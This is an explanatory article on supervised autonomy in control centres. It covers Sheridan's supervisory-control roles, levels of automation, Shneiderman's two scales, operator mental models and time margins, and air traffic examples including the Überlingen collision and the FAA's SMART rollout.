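# Supervised autonomy in control centres: how operators oversee highly automated systems

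## Supervisory control: what the machine does and what the operator does

Supervised autonomy is a way of running large or dangerous processes in which machines do most of the work, while people in a control centre watch them, direct them and sometimes overrule them. For example, a vessel of reacting liquid in a chemical plant may need to stay at 180 degrees Celsius. When the temperature rises to 181, an automatic controller opens the cooling-water valve a little further. The operator, who is also monitoring forty other readings, sees on a screen that the temperature has risen and then levelled off. She checks that the valve can still open further, reduces the feed rate slightly because the cooling water is warmer than usual, and leaves a note for the morning shift.

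Air traffic centres, power-grid control rooms and air-defence batteries all use some version of this arrangement, which engineers call supervisory control, some with far less time to spare. Researchers have long asked what an operator must know about the machine to supervise it, and whether a machine whose behaviour she can foresee is worth the loss of speed or efficiency. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has answered both questions optimistically, but his answers make sense only in light of the older work he disputes.

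### Sheridan's definition and the five roles

The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with office life. A manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarise what happened for the manager. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) puts computers in the place of the staff. The report came out of a 1983 workshop convened by a committee of the US National Research Council and chaired by Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT.

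In Sheridan and Hennessy's strict definition of supervisory control, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes a control loop through sensors, effectors (valves, motors, anything that acts on the world) and the environment. Closing the loop means measuring, acting, measuring the effect and acting again, without needing a person's approval. Their looser definition also covers a computer that only processes data for a display, or that expands a short command into detailed steps without checking the result. They add that the operator sees and acts only through the computer, so the two kinds of system can look the same to her, and she may not know which one she is using. They apply the term to vehicles, continuous processes such as power generation, and robots. *The Human Side of Automation*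 (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) later applied lessons about automation to air-defence command.

The operator has five jobs, which run in a cycle. She first plans what the automation should do and when it should stop. She then instructs the computer by turning the plan into set points, the target values that a controller is meant to hold. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) calls this step teaching. While the automation runs, she monitors it and makes small adjustments to the set points. When something goes wrong or a task ends, she intervenes, interrupting the automatic loop to start a different task, handle an emergency or free equipment for repair. Finally, she learns from the experience how to plan better next time.

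These jobs run at very different speeds. The operator monitors and adjusts in a quick inner loop, usually gives new instructions after intervening, and uses what they have learned to revise the plans only at long intervals. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is a lift attendant who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open". The attendant monitors and intervenes but hardly needs to do the other three jobs.

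The five functions do not include diagnosis, which means finding out what has gone wrong. Sheridan's own 1984 paper makes it a separate step between monitoring and intervening, and a later list from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) includes it as one of six functions. Diagnosis deserves a separate place because an operator who intervenes quickly on a wrong diagnosis can do more damage than a machine left to itself.

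### The parts of a control centre

The operator rarely sees the vessel or the aircraft, so she relies on sensors such as thermometers, flow meters, radars and voltage transformers. If a vessel's temperature sensor sticks at a normal reading of 180 degrees, the vessel will look normal on her screen whatever its actual temperature.

The readings go to automatic controllers. A typical controller repeatedly subtracts the reading from the set point and moves a valve or motor to reduce the difference. Sheridan distinguishes these low-level computers from the high-level computer the operator uses, which passes her commands down to them and brings summaries back up to her. One high-level computer can serve many low-level ones, which lets one person look after forty vessels. This arrangement also puts distance, and often delay, between her and each vessel.

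The process is too complex for anyone to follow in full, so the designer of a display has to choose what to leave out. Sheridan and Hennessy wanted a system that shows all the information a decision needs and no more, in the most understandable form, draws attention to failures, and either suggests actions or lays out the likely results of the alternatives. They also saw that summaries can mislead an operator when the process no longer fits the concepts behind the display, so they proposed giving the operator two views, one of the summary and one of the details themselves.

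An alarm sounds and lights up when a reading crosses a threshold. It indicates a symptom but doesn't identify the cause, and a single fault such as a failed pump can set off many alarms by pushing many readings past their thresholds. Manual controls let the operator move a valve directly, switch a controller from automatic to manual, or shut the process down. Operators use these controls every hour in some control rooms and almost never in others.

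Logs record readings, alarms and commands. In *Human-Centered AI*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Shneiderman calls for every robot to have the equivalent of a flight data recorder, so that investigators can reconstruct failures and near misses. Sheridan and Hennessy described a more immediate use, for the operator on shift. Using its stored history and a model of the process, a computer could help her find out what happened and when, and could run the model ahead of real time to show what would happen if she took a particular action.

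### In-the-loop and on-the-loop

People who write about highly automated systems usually classify them by where the human stands relative to "the loop". One way to define the terms is by what happens if the operator does nothing. If the machine has to wait for someone to approve or perform the action, the operator is in the loop. If the machine acts anyway, but the operator is watching and could stop or change the action, the operator is on the loop.

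The test applies to each action, so operators of a single system can be on-the-loop for some actions and in-the-loop for others. In the nuclear power plants that Sheridan and Hennessy describe, extreme abnormalities electronically trigger safeguards that insert neutron-absorbing rods into the core and inject coolant at high pressure. Nobody has to give permission, but operators can throttle the pumps afterwards, so they are on-the-loop for coolant injection. With less threatening failures, the same operators manage the whole response and nothing happens until they act, so they are in-the-loop. Calling the whole plant one or the other would hide the most important fact about it, which is which events trigger an automatic response and which depend on the operators.

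Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would go further and drop the phrase "human in the loop". The title is modelled on "greenwashing", because mentioning a human in the loop reassures the public without specifying what the human does. The phrase often means only that there is human input "at some level". Their main argument is that it confuses two kinds of loop. A person in an information loop is told what is going on and normally need not act, whereas a control loop sends instructions back to the thing it measures and by default changes something. A person can therefore be in an information loop without being in a control loop. They also cite a review by Vaccaro and co-authors of more than a hundred studies of decision-making, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. This was clearest where the AI was already better than the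 people, so putting a person in the loop does not by itself improve decisions.

The objection Wilson and colleagues raise applies only partly to control centres. It is aimed mainly at systems that decide about people, in finance or healthcare for example, where the decision does not feed back into the inputs. They accept that Sheridan's diagrams of remote control show a real loop, with sensors at one end and actuators at the other, and they propose the same test of whether a machine acts unless halted or needs a positive instruction. The part of their objection that does apply concerns information. Kaber and Endsley's *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* classes accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as a form of out-of-the-loop performance, alongside plain monitoring. An operator who must press "approve" is in-the-loop by the do-nothing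 test, but she may still have no idea what she is approving. The two labels are therefore useful only for describing what happens by default if the operator does nothing. What she can see, when she can step in and whether stepping in changes anything are separate questions that need answering for each case.

### Ten levels, four stages and two scales

The do-nothing test also clarifies the best-known list in the field, the ten levels of automation. The list came out of Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people could control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. The most quoted version is a condensed one from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The table below paraphrases that version, with the test in the right-hand column.

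| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It acts when the time runs out |
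| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It acts, and she finds out |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if she asks | It acts, and she does not find out |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if its own rules call for it | It acts, and she may not find out |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It acts, and she has no say |

The dividing line is between levels 5 and 6, where the default changes. From level 7 to level 9, the machine has the same authority to act, but the operator gets less information. Some levels therefore differ in authority and others in transparency, which is how far a system shows its operator what it is doing, why, and what it will do next.

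Parasuraman and colleagues split the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Each stage has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. For the vessel in the chemical plant, measurement is automatic, analysis is fairly automatic in the form of trend lines, the operator chooses the feed rate and an automatic valve applies it. A single level for the whole plant would hide these differences. Laboratory researchers then looked for the best level. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate levels as a way of keeping operators involved. It is uncertain how well such results apply outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the engineer David Kaber, agree with him that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe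 what operators of complex systems do.

Shneiderman (2020) makes a more basic objection in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, calling the ten levels "mind-limiting" because a single line from human control to automation implies that more of one means less of the other. He told TechTalks, in an interview carried by The Next Web (2022), that the levels keep alive the misguided idea of a "zero-sum game". He also objects to the four stages, which he reads as still pointing towards full automation.

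That last charge seems unfair. Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, reasoning that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace it. Shneiderman himself reports that Sheridan was surprised readers took the published levels so seriously. But Shneiderman is right about the list's later influence. The car industry's six levels of driving automation follow the same pattern, and anyone who reads them quickly will take the top level as the goal.

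He proposes two scales instead, one for automation and one for human control. Clocks and mousetraps are low on both. Piano playing is meant to be high on control and low on automation. Airbags, pacemakers and defensive weapons are high on automation and low on control, because no one has time to intervene. He wants most complex systems to be high on both. He also marks two danger zones at the extremes, excessive human control and excessive automation. Designers prevent the first with interlocks, such as the one that stops a pilot from engaging reverse thrust in the air. His examples of the second include the Boeing 737 MAX, whose makers left an automatic system out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it, and the Patriot missile system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq War.

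His most detailed example is a pump for pain medicine. A plain drip gives a fixed dose, with little automation and little control. A pump that sets doses using the time of day and body sensors has more automation, but no sensor measures how much pain the patient feels. A pump with a trigger lets the patient decide when to take a dose, with a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses. The fourth design keeps the trigger, uses machine learning to set the dose, and adds a hospital control centre where staff watch hundreds of pumps, deal with failures and review the records.

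Whether the fourth design is high on human control depends on what "control" means. The patient still decides when to ask for a dose, but the pump now decides how much to give, which in the third design was largely the patient's choice. Staff in the control centre oversee a whole fleet of pumps, but their oversight comes after most of the doses. If "control" means choosing goals and limits, Shneiderman's two scales can vary independently. A thermostat, another of his examples, lets residents set the temperature but not choose when the burner lights, and they are content with that. If "control" means a say over each action before it takes effect, more automation means less human control whenever the machine is faster than the person. Shneiderman effectively accepts this by placing airbags and pacemakers in the corner for high automation and low human control. He lists objective measures of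 control and autonomy as a task for future research. Until these exist, a claim that a system is high on both needs to state what the person controls.

### The control-centre claim

Shneiderman uses control centres as evidence that systems can combine high automation with high human control. His chapter *Assured Autonomy and Control Centers* (2022) contrasts "supervised autonomy" with the goal of building systems that work without human intervention. It describes a strategy that combines extensive automation by algorithms with a user interface that supports human control and oversight. According to the chapter, NASA, industry, utilities, the military and air traffic control already work this way. They use rich forms of AI to optimise performance, but their operators "have a clear mental model of what will happen next" and place a high value on predictable machine behaviour.

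The Next Web's *Why we need human-centered AI* lists the equipment that Ben Shneiderman associates with control centres: panels dense with information, feedback for each action, and an audit trail for later investigation. It also quotes his book, which calls for great care and constant review of the machine's performance where rapid response requires it to act alone. In his essay for Issues in Science and Technology, he wants automation to be predictable for moral reasons as much as practical ones. People who depend on it must be able to anticipate what it will do, because they are responsible for the outcome, not the machine.

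The claim that high automation and high human control can go together if operators have a clear mental model needs different evidence from the claim that operators in real control centres have such a model. The second claim is much easier to get wrong, because on a quiet day operators with good and poor models watch the same steady screens, and the difference shows when the process does something unusual.

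### Mental models and situation awareness

A mental model is what an operator believes about how the system works and uses to predict what it will do next. Sheridan's 1984 paper divides these beliefs into those about the process, the outside forces that act on it, and the objectives. They can take the form of pictures, tables or if-then rules. An operator who understands the process can test an action mentally and reject it if it fails, before trying it on the real system. Without that understanding, she can control the process only by trial and error.

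In one student project that Sheridan describes, Frank Laritz had five people experiment with a sealed box without ever seeing its circuit. They turned its inputs up and down, switched hidden faults on, and watched two outputs. They then wrote rules in ordinary words, such as "when A is low and C is high, it is fault 2". These loose rules came naturally to people and predicted the box's responses effectively. A mental model good enough for prediction can therefore be much simpler than the machine, which helps the operators of modern plants.

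Sheridan also separates two things that ordinary speech runs together, having definite beliefs and having correct ones. Suppose a plant could be in any of 16 states, and the operator gives state $i$ the probability $p_i$. He measures her knowledge by how far her beliefs depart from knowing nothing:

$$K = \log_2 16 - \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}$$

If she is certain of one state, $K$ is 4 bits. If she gives one state a half and two others a quarter each, it is 2.5 bits. The truth does not appear in the formula at all. For that he needs a second quantity, the mismatch between her beliefs and a reference distribution $q$. One version is

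$$C = \sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

When the plant really is in state $s$, $C$ reduces to $\log_2 (1/p_s)$. An operator who gave the true state a probability of one half is off by 1 bit, and one who gave it a sixteenth is off by 4. For an operator who had ruled it out, $C$ is infinite. Sheridan considers this reasonable because, under Bayes' rule, no amount of evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. People are less rigid than the formula, though he also cites work by William Rouse in which people searching for faults looked for evidence that confirmed their guess and paid little attention to evidence against it. An operator who is sure and wrong has a very clear mental model, so Shneiderman's claim needs more than clarity.

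To predict what a system will do, an operator needs situation awareness as well as a mental model. Situation awareness means noticing what is happening now, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what comes next. Unlike a mental model, which lasts for years, it can be out of date within a minute. The operator of the chemical vessel may know that the controller opens the valve when the liquid warms, but if she has not noticed that the valve is already fully open, her forecast will be wrong.

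Nearly forty years before Shneiderman's chapter, Sheridan and Hennessy considered it fundamental to control that the consequences of an action can be predicted, whether a person or a controller starts it. They also gave trust two dimensions, how predictable the consequences are and how desirable they are. The second dimension matters because behaviour is predictable, in the sense used here, if a trained operator can correctly foresee it from the situation and the displays, and a machine can meet that standard and still do its job badly. A controller limited to moves its operator can anticipate might also have to forgo some efficient ones. Too little trust is a problem as well, because an operator who doubts the automation spends her time checking low-level functions and, beyond some point, does the work herself.

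### Bainbridge's argument and the time margin

The strongest reason to doubt that operators keep good mental models came from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate what they can because they regard people as unreliable, and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that they could not work out how to automate. These tasks nearly always include watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

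Monitoring and taking over are both hard. People are poor at watching for rare events on a screen that changes little. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation because the process is by then behaving abnormally, yet automation has removed the routine work through which operators acquire and keep that skill. Knowledge that people seldom use also becomes harder to recall. The first generation of supervisors can rely on what they learned as manual operators, but their successors never had that job. Bainbridge added that good automatic control can hide a fault. As a cooling system slowly clogs, the controller keeps opening the valve further, so the temperature stays steady until the valve is fully open. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

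High automation and high human control may still be able to coexist, but designers cannot assume that operators will retain a mental model of the system after learning it once. Shneiderman, who cites Bainbridge among the critics of autonomy, admits that fading skills and wandering attention remain difficult questions for his own approach. He suggests audit trails, better feedback and retraining. These may well help, but audit trails are useful only after the event.

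During the event what counts is time. The time margin is the time left before harm, minus the time the operator needs:

$$M = T_{\text{harm}} - (t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}})$$

Suppose the cooling pump on the vessel fails. The liquid starts at 180 degrees and warms by 2 degrees a minute, so it reaches the dangerous temperature of 210 degrees in 15 minutes. The alarm sounds at 186 degrees, after 3 minutes, and the operator picks it out from the others a minute later. She needs 5 minutes to find the cause, 1 to decide what to do, and 3 to start the spare pump and let the cooling take hold. That makes 13 minutes in total, which leaves a margin of 2 minutes. If she first spends another 5 minutes suspecting a faulty thermometer, the cooling takes hold 3 minutes too late.

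Engineers can widen the margin in several ways. An alarm at 182 degrees would sound 2 minutes earlier, but it would also sound more often on nights when nothing is wrong. A display that put the pump's status next to the temperature might save most of the diagnosis time. Engineers could also install an automatic shutdown at 205 degrees. The operator would then be on-the-loop for that action, and much of the human control over it would lie with whoever chose that temperature, perhaps years before. The margin also depends on practice. An operator who has dealt with three pump failures this year may need 1 minute for the diagnosis, but if the automation has handled every disturbance for the last ten years, she may need 5 minutes or more.

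## Air traffic control centres: software that advises and controllers who decide

Controllers in an en-route centre, which handles aircraft between airports, act long before aircraft come near each other, because two airliners flying towards each other at cruising speed close 15 nautical miles in less than a minute. The operator of the chemical vessel, by comparison, had 15 minutes before the liquid became dangerous. Most of the automation in the centre is there to show controllers problems earlier.

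### Sectors, separation and flow

A centre divides its airspace into sectors, blocks of sky with fixed sides, a floor and a ceiling, each with its own radio frequency. Two people usually run a busy sector. One watches the radar and talks to the pilots, while the other looks at flights about to arrive and agrees with neighbouring sectors where and at what height each will cross the boundary. When traffic thins out at night, supervisors merge sectors, so fewer people are on duty and each covers a larger area.

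Controllers must normally keep airliners cruising under radar control at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Either distance is enough by itself, so airliners routinely cross directly above one another. Other minimum distances apply near airports and over oceans.

The radar display shows the controller the sector from above. A symbol marks each aircraft, and a label beside it gives the call sign, height and speed. Height appears only as a number, so the controller has to read the labels to tell whether two symbols that merge on the screen are 2,000 feet apart or about to collide. In the United States, a single system supplies the radar displays and flight data at all 20 centres in the continental states, according to *En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM)*, a document named after the system and published by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA),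 which runs US air traffic control.

Air traffic control only partly fits the description of supervised autonomy, though Shneiderman names it among the fields that already practise it. A radar controller's computer measures and displays, the controller decides, and the pilots act on her instructions, so the computer does not close a control loop. The autopilot does, but the pilots supervise it. The controller therefore has a clear idea of what will happen next largely because she gave the instructions herself, which makes her a weaker example for Shneiderman than she first appears.

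Managing traffic flow is a separate job from keeping aircraft apart, and traffic managers do it. Hours before flights arrive, they compare the number of aircraft expected in each sector with the number its controllers can handle. If there are too many, they hold some flights on the ground or reroute others. A poor flow decision usually causes delays and wastes fuel, whereas a poor decision about separation can kill people. The two jobs are still linked, because a controller with twenty aircraft has half as much attention for each as a controller with ten.

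### How far ahead the tools look

Controllers have two main kinds of software for detecting conflicts. A medium-term conflict probe compares planned routes and heights up to about 20 minutes ahead. A short-term conflict alert extends each aircraft's present track and warns the controller when a pair is about two minutes from breaking the separation rules. Settings vary between centres.

Airliners carry a third tool, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works without help from the ground. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and uses their replies to estimate how soon each will reach its closest point. At cruising height, the pilots get a traffic advisory about 48 seconds before that point, telling them to look out for the other aircraft. At about 35 seconds, they get a resolution advisory, which is an order to climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft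 coordinate by radio so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

Suppose two airliners at 36,000 feet, each flying at 480 knots, are on tracks that cross at right angles, and both will reach the crossing point at the same moment. Each covers 8 nautical miles a minute, so the distance between them shrinks by

$$8\sqrt{2} \approx 11.3 \text{ nautical miles a minute}$$

They come within 5 miles of each other about 27 seconds before they would collide. The warnings arrive in this order:

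| Event | Who gets the warning | Distance apart (nautical miles) | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-term probe finds the conflict | Controller | 231 | 20 min 27 s |
| Short-term conflict alert | Controller | 28 | 2 min 27 s |
| TCAS traffic advisory | Pilots | 9 | 48 s |
| TCAS resolution advisory | Pilots | 6.6 | 35 s |
| Separation is lost | | 5 | 27 s |

After the short-term alert, the controller might take 10 seconds to notice it, 10 to find the pair and check their heights, 5 to choose a solution, and 10 to give the instruction and hear the pilot repeat it. The aircraft then needs perhaps 40 seconds to begin descending and lose 1,000 feet. This takes 75 of the 120 seconds before separation is lost, leaving a margin of 45 seconds. If she spends the first minute at another screen, the margin is minus 15 seconds. She has then broken the separation rule, though the aircraft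 still reach a safe vertical distance 12 seconds before their paths cross.

The medium-term probe gives her almost 19 minutes to spare, but its forecasts are less reliable. If the wind forecast is wrong by 5 knots, an aircraft will be 1.7 miles from its predicted position after 20 minutes, and uncertainty about how fast an aircraft will climb matters even more. As with the vessel's temperature alarm, earlier warnings bring more false ones.

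TCAS leaves no time for discussion. If both crews respond within five seconds, and one climbs while the other descends at 1,500 feet a minute, they open a gap of well over 1,000 feet before their tracks cross. If both descend at that rate, they gain no separation.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 collided above the German town of Überlingen, on Lake Constance, after both crews descended. The Tupolev was carrying 69 people, many of them children, from Moscow to Barcelona. The Boeing was flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. All 71 people died. Before the descent, both aircraft were at 36,000 feet on crossing tracks, in German airspace that the Swiss company Skyguide controlled from Zurich. The German accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the event in its report of May 2004.

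Two controllers were on the night shift in Zurich, but one was resting, a practice that Skyguide's management had tolerated for years. The other was covering the whole airspace when a delayed Airbus approached Friedrichshafen, and he had to guide it in from a second workstation with its own radar screen and radio frequency. He tried several times to telephone the Friedrichshafen tower but could not get through because technicians had shut down the main telephone system for maintenance and the backup had a fault.

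Technicians were working on the radar computers as well. The minimum separation had gone up from 5 to 7 nautical miles for the night, and the visual part of the short-term conflict alert was out of service. The notices about the work did not specify which equipment the controllers would lose. At the neighbouring German centre in Karlsruhe, the conflict alert went off about two minutes before the collision. The controller there repeatedly tried to warn Zurich, but his calls did not get through either.

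The Zurich controller noticed the two aircraft with less than a minute left. The BFU's timings allow a comparison between what happened in that minute and what he knew:

| Seconds before collision | Event | What the Zurich controller knew |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS gives both crews a traffic advisory | Nothing |
| 43 | He tells the Tupolev crew to descend quickly | His own instruction |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend | Nothing |
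| 32 | The audible conflict alert sounds in Zurich | Nobody in the room heard it |
| 29 | He repeats his instruction and the Tupolev crew acknowledge it | That the crew were complying |
| 13 | The Boeing crew report by radio that they are descending on TCAS orders | He did not hear the call |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster | Nothing |

The Tupolev crew were already starting to descend when they received a TCAS command to climb. On the cockpit recording, the co-pilot points out the command and the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down. The controller then told them that the other aircraft was to their right at 36,000 feet, but it was to their left and already descending. Once the crew had acknowledged his second instruction, he believed he had solved the problem and went back to the Airbus.

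His instruction was reasonable, if late, given the information he had. TCAS also worked as designed, and the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed it. The danger came from combining the two. An experienced controller could have guessed that two airliners so close together would soon get TCAS advisories, but not which crew would be told to climb, because the onboard units coordinate that with each other and his display did not show the result. TCAS was therefore not predictable for him by the definition used here, however regular its logic. He also had no way of knowing which order the pilots would obey.

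The BFU found that international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described TCAS as an addition to the more important protection of obeying the controller. Two Japan Airlines aircraft had already narrowly missed each other in January 2001 after one crew followed a controller's order that contradicted a TCAS advisory. After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization stated explicitly that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if a controller tells them to do the opposite.

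That change settles which order pilots should follow, but it does not make the controller aware of the second order. The BFU also recommended developing a way to send resolution advisories to controllers' screens automatically, which some centres have since introduced. Going by the times in the table, an advisory on the screen at 36 seconds might have stopped the controller from repeating his instruction at 29 seconds. However, the message takes a few seconds to arrive, and a controller who sees it may be tempted to intervene when it is best to stay silent. On balance the display seems worth having, provided that controllers also train to stay silent during an advisory.

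### SMART: advice about traffic flow

The FAA's newest tool, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), forecasts where traffic will exceed capacity and recommends different routes and departure times, but it gives no orders to aircraft. The Boston company Air Space Intelligence is building it under a 12-year, $875 million contract. According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, SMART combines 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, and is meant to cut delays and cancellations, not to improve safety.

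The FAA started limited operations on 21 September 2026, with flights at the three main airports around Washington. Daleo had reported that the first demonstration would focus on en-route airspace at 24,000 feet and above. On 10 November the FAA announced it was extending the tool to the airspace of all 22 en-route centres.

In *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route*, Pope (2026) describes how specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the software's output and send scheduling recommendations to the FAA's national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre passes them to the facilities responsible for the airspace, where local managers decide whether to act. People are involved at every stage, and if none of them acts, the flight keeps its original plan. ExecutiveGov reports the FAA's assurance that SMART cannot take control of an aircraft.

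Traffic managers have the authority to decide, as Phillip Buckendorf, the company's chief executive, says in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026): "They make the decision, they are the decider." But the manager who accepts a recommendation doesn't have to separate the aircraft that it sends into a sector. The controller who does may see only that more traffic than usual is coming from the west, with no indication of why. She can still turn an individual aircraft, but it is less clear whether she can challenge the plan.

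The FAA reported that the tool had helped reroute 180 flights by 10 November, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is a total of 30 hours of flying time over 50 days, from an average of fewer than four flights a day. The agency's most striking example, reported in Scripps News' *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide*, is a flight from Tampa to Dallas that saved 42 minutes.

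These figures are hard to assess. Infobae's *Estados Unidos usará IA en todo su espacio aéreo para reordenar vuelos* (2026) points out that the FAA did not explain how it calculated them or what it compared them with. A flight can appear to have saved 10 minutes if it is compared with a route that traffic managers would have changed anyway. Infobae also cites the magazine Airways, which observed that the FAA did not give the share of recommendations that facilities accepted. That number would help, but managers who accept 98 per cent of the advice may be getting very good advice or may have stopped checking it. To tell which, the FAA would have to look at what happened after the accepted recommendations, and ideally at how managers responded to some that were wrong.

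In Texas Public Radio's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026), the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, said it had no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART and so could not speak to its effect on controllers. The union did not say it opposed SMART, but the developers worked without the organisation best placed to tell them what a changed traffic pattern looks like to a controller working a sector.

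More than two dozen lawmakers went further in a letter of 9 October, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026). They asked the FAA to pause the tool until the agency had explained the safety testing, and wrote that some frontline staff had only days' notice of the rollout or none. They raised concerns about automation bias, particularly among overworked staff. They also asked how much weight controllers and traffic managers should give a recommendation, whether they could override one after local managers had accepted it, and whether anyone recorded the overrides. These are good questions about supervision, and the FAA could answer them without revealing how the software works.

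FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* reports that members of the House transportation committee separately requested an audit, fearing that the tool might "hallucinate safety-critical information". This worry seems less relevant to SMART, because hallucination is mainly a failing of generative models, which produce text or images, and Davis's *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* describes SMART as predictive machine learning. A predictive model can still be badly wrong, for instance in weather unlike anything in its training data, and its forecasts can look equally precise whether right or wrong.

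The lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation would precede any nationwide deployment. Counted from 21 September, it would have lasted until 20 December, but the extension came on day 50. Davis reports that officials described phased operational testing, staff training and assessments before the expansion. Yet *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that 24 House Democrats wrote on 24 November that they had still received no substantive information proving that the FAA had validated the system. They also raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace. The FAA may have validated the system, but until it publishes the results, outsiders have only its assurance and the average saving on 180 flights.

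### The ground stop of 13 November

Three days after the extension, the FAA halted takeoffs nationwide for about four hours. More than 10,000 flights were late that day and 5,000 did not fly, according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026). The timing led to speculation that SMART was involved, which Air Space Intelligence quickly denied. The FAA also ruled the tool out because, according to Ryan, SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

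Both had an interest in saying so, but the later evidence points firmly to the telecommunications network. *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*, an Associated Press report published by WSVN, covers FAA administrator Bryan Bedford's testimony to Congress. A technician from the contractor L3Harris tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. He tried again on 13 November, unaware of a fault in the fibre-optic line, and forced the installation through. The router then flooded the network with messages over a backup copper line, and controllers at 17 of the 22 en-route centres reported intermittent radar and radio signals.

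The parties disagree about who is to blame. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports that L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. According to CBS News' *Problems at FAA run far deeper than what was blamed*, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators that technicians had misconfigured the new router. The router's maker says the device worked as the installer had configured it. None of them attributes any part of the failure to SMART, though L3Harris had every reason to blame another company's software if it could.

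The ground stop also shows that an operator can act well without knowing the cause of a problem. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026), the FAA knew only that the system was overloaded and that lives would be at risk if it failed. Keeping aircraft on the ground was the right response to almost any cause, and each grounded flight gave controllers more time for those already in the air. Air traffic control has this option because most of its traffic starts on the ground. However, ground stops are expensive and don't help two aircraft that are already converging.

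### Software that would control the aircraft

Several European projects aim to give software part of the controller's job. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) built the Digital Interactive Reliable Controller, or DIRC, during a four-year project called LOKI. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*, DIRC carries out some tasks independently and coordinates with a human controller on who does what as the situation changes. DLR reported that, in simulations, a controller working with DIRC managed up to 25 per cent more traffic than the current maximum workload for a sector.

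The 25 per cent is therefore an upper figure from a simulator, not from live traffic. The increase could also leave a controller with too many aircraft if DIRC fails. Suppose a sector's limit is 16 aircraft, based on what a controller can handle, and DIRC raises it to 20. If DIRC stops working while she is handling 12 aircraft and it is handling eight, she must take over all 20. That is four more than the old limit, and she has not been watching eight of them closely. To show that the extra traffic is safe, DLR would need to simulate this failure at full load and measure how long controllers take to regain awareness of all the traffic. Otherwise the sector can accept only as much traffic as a controller could manage alone, which removes much of the gain.

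EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation organisation, runs a centre at Maastricht that controls the upper airspace over Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and north-west Germany. The centre's ARGOS project aims to find conflicts, work out clearances and, when traffic is light and simple, send the clearances to aircraft by data link under a controller's supervision. Controllers would still handle complicated traffic. Starting with easier traffic is sensible, but accidents can happen in light traffic too. Zurich was quiet on the night of the Überlingen collision, which is why one controller was resting. Under ARGOS, controllers would give the fewest instructions themselves during quiet hours, so they would have the least to keep their attention on the traffic.

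Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider, is further from operational use. The researchers are building a digital twin of UK airspace, a simulation based on real traffic data, and developing software agents that control aircraft inside it. They have tested agents on simulator exercises used to train and examine human controllers. Instructors judge whether an agent's instructions are safe and orderly, and whether a colleague could follow what it is doing. Because the exercises were designed to expose the mistakes people make, an agent could pass them all and still fail in a way that no trainee has. Controllers may also reject a safe solution because they would have chosen a different one, and experimenters have tested how often this happens.

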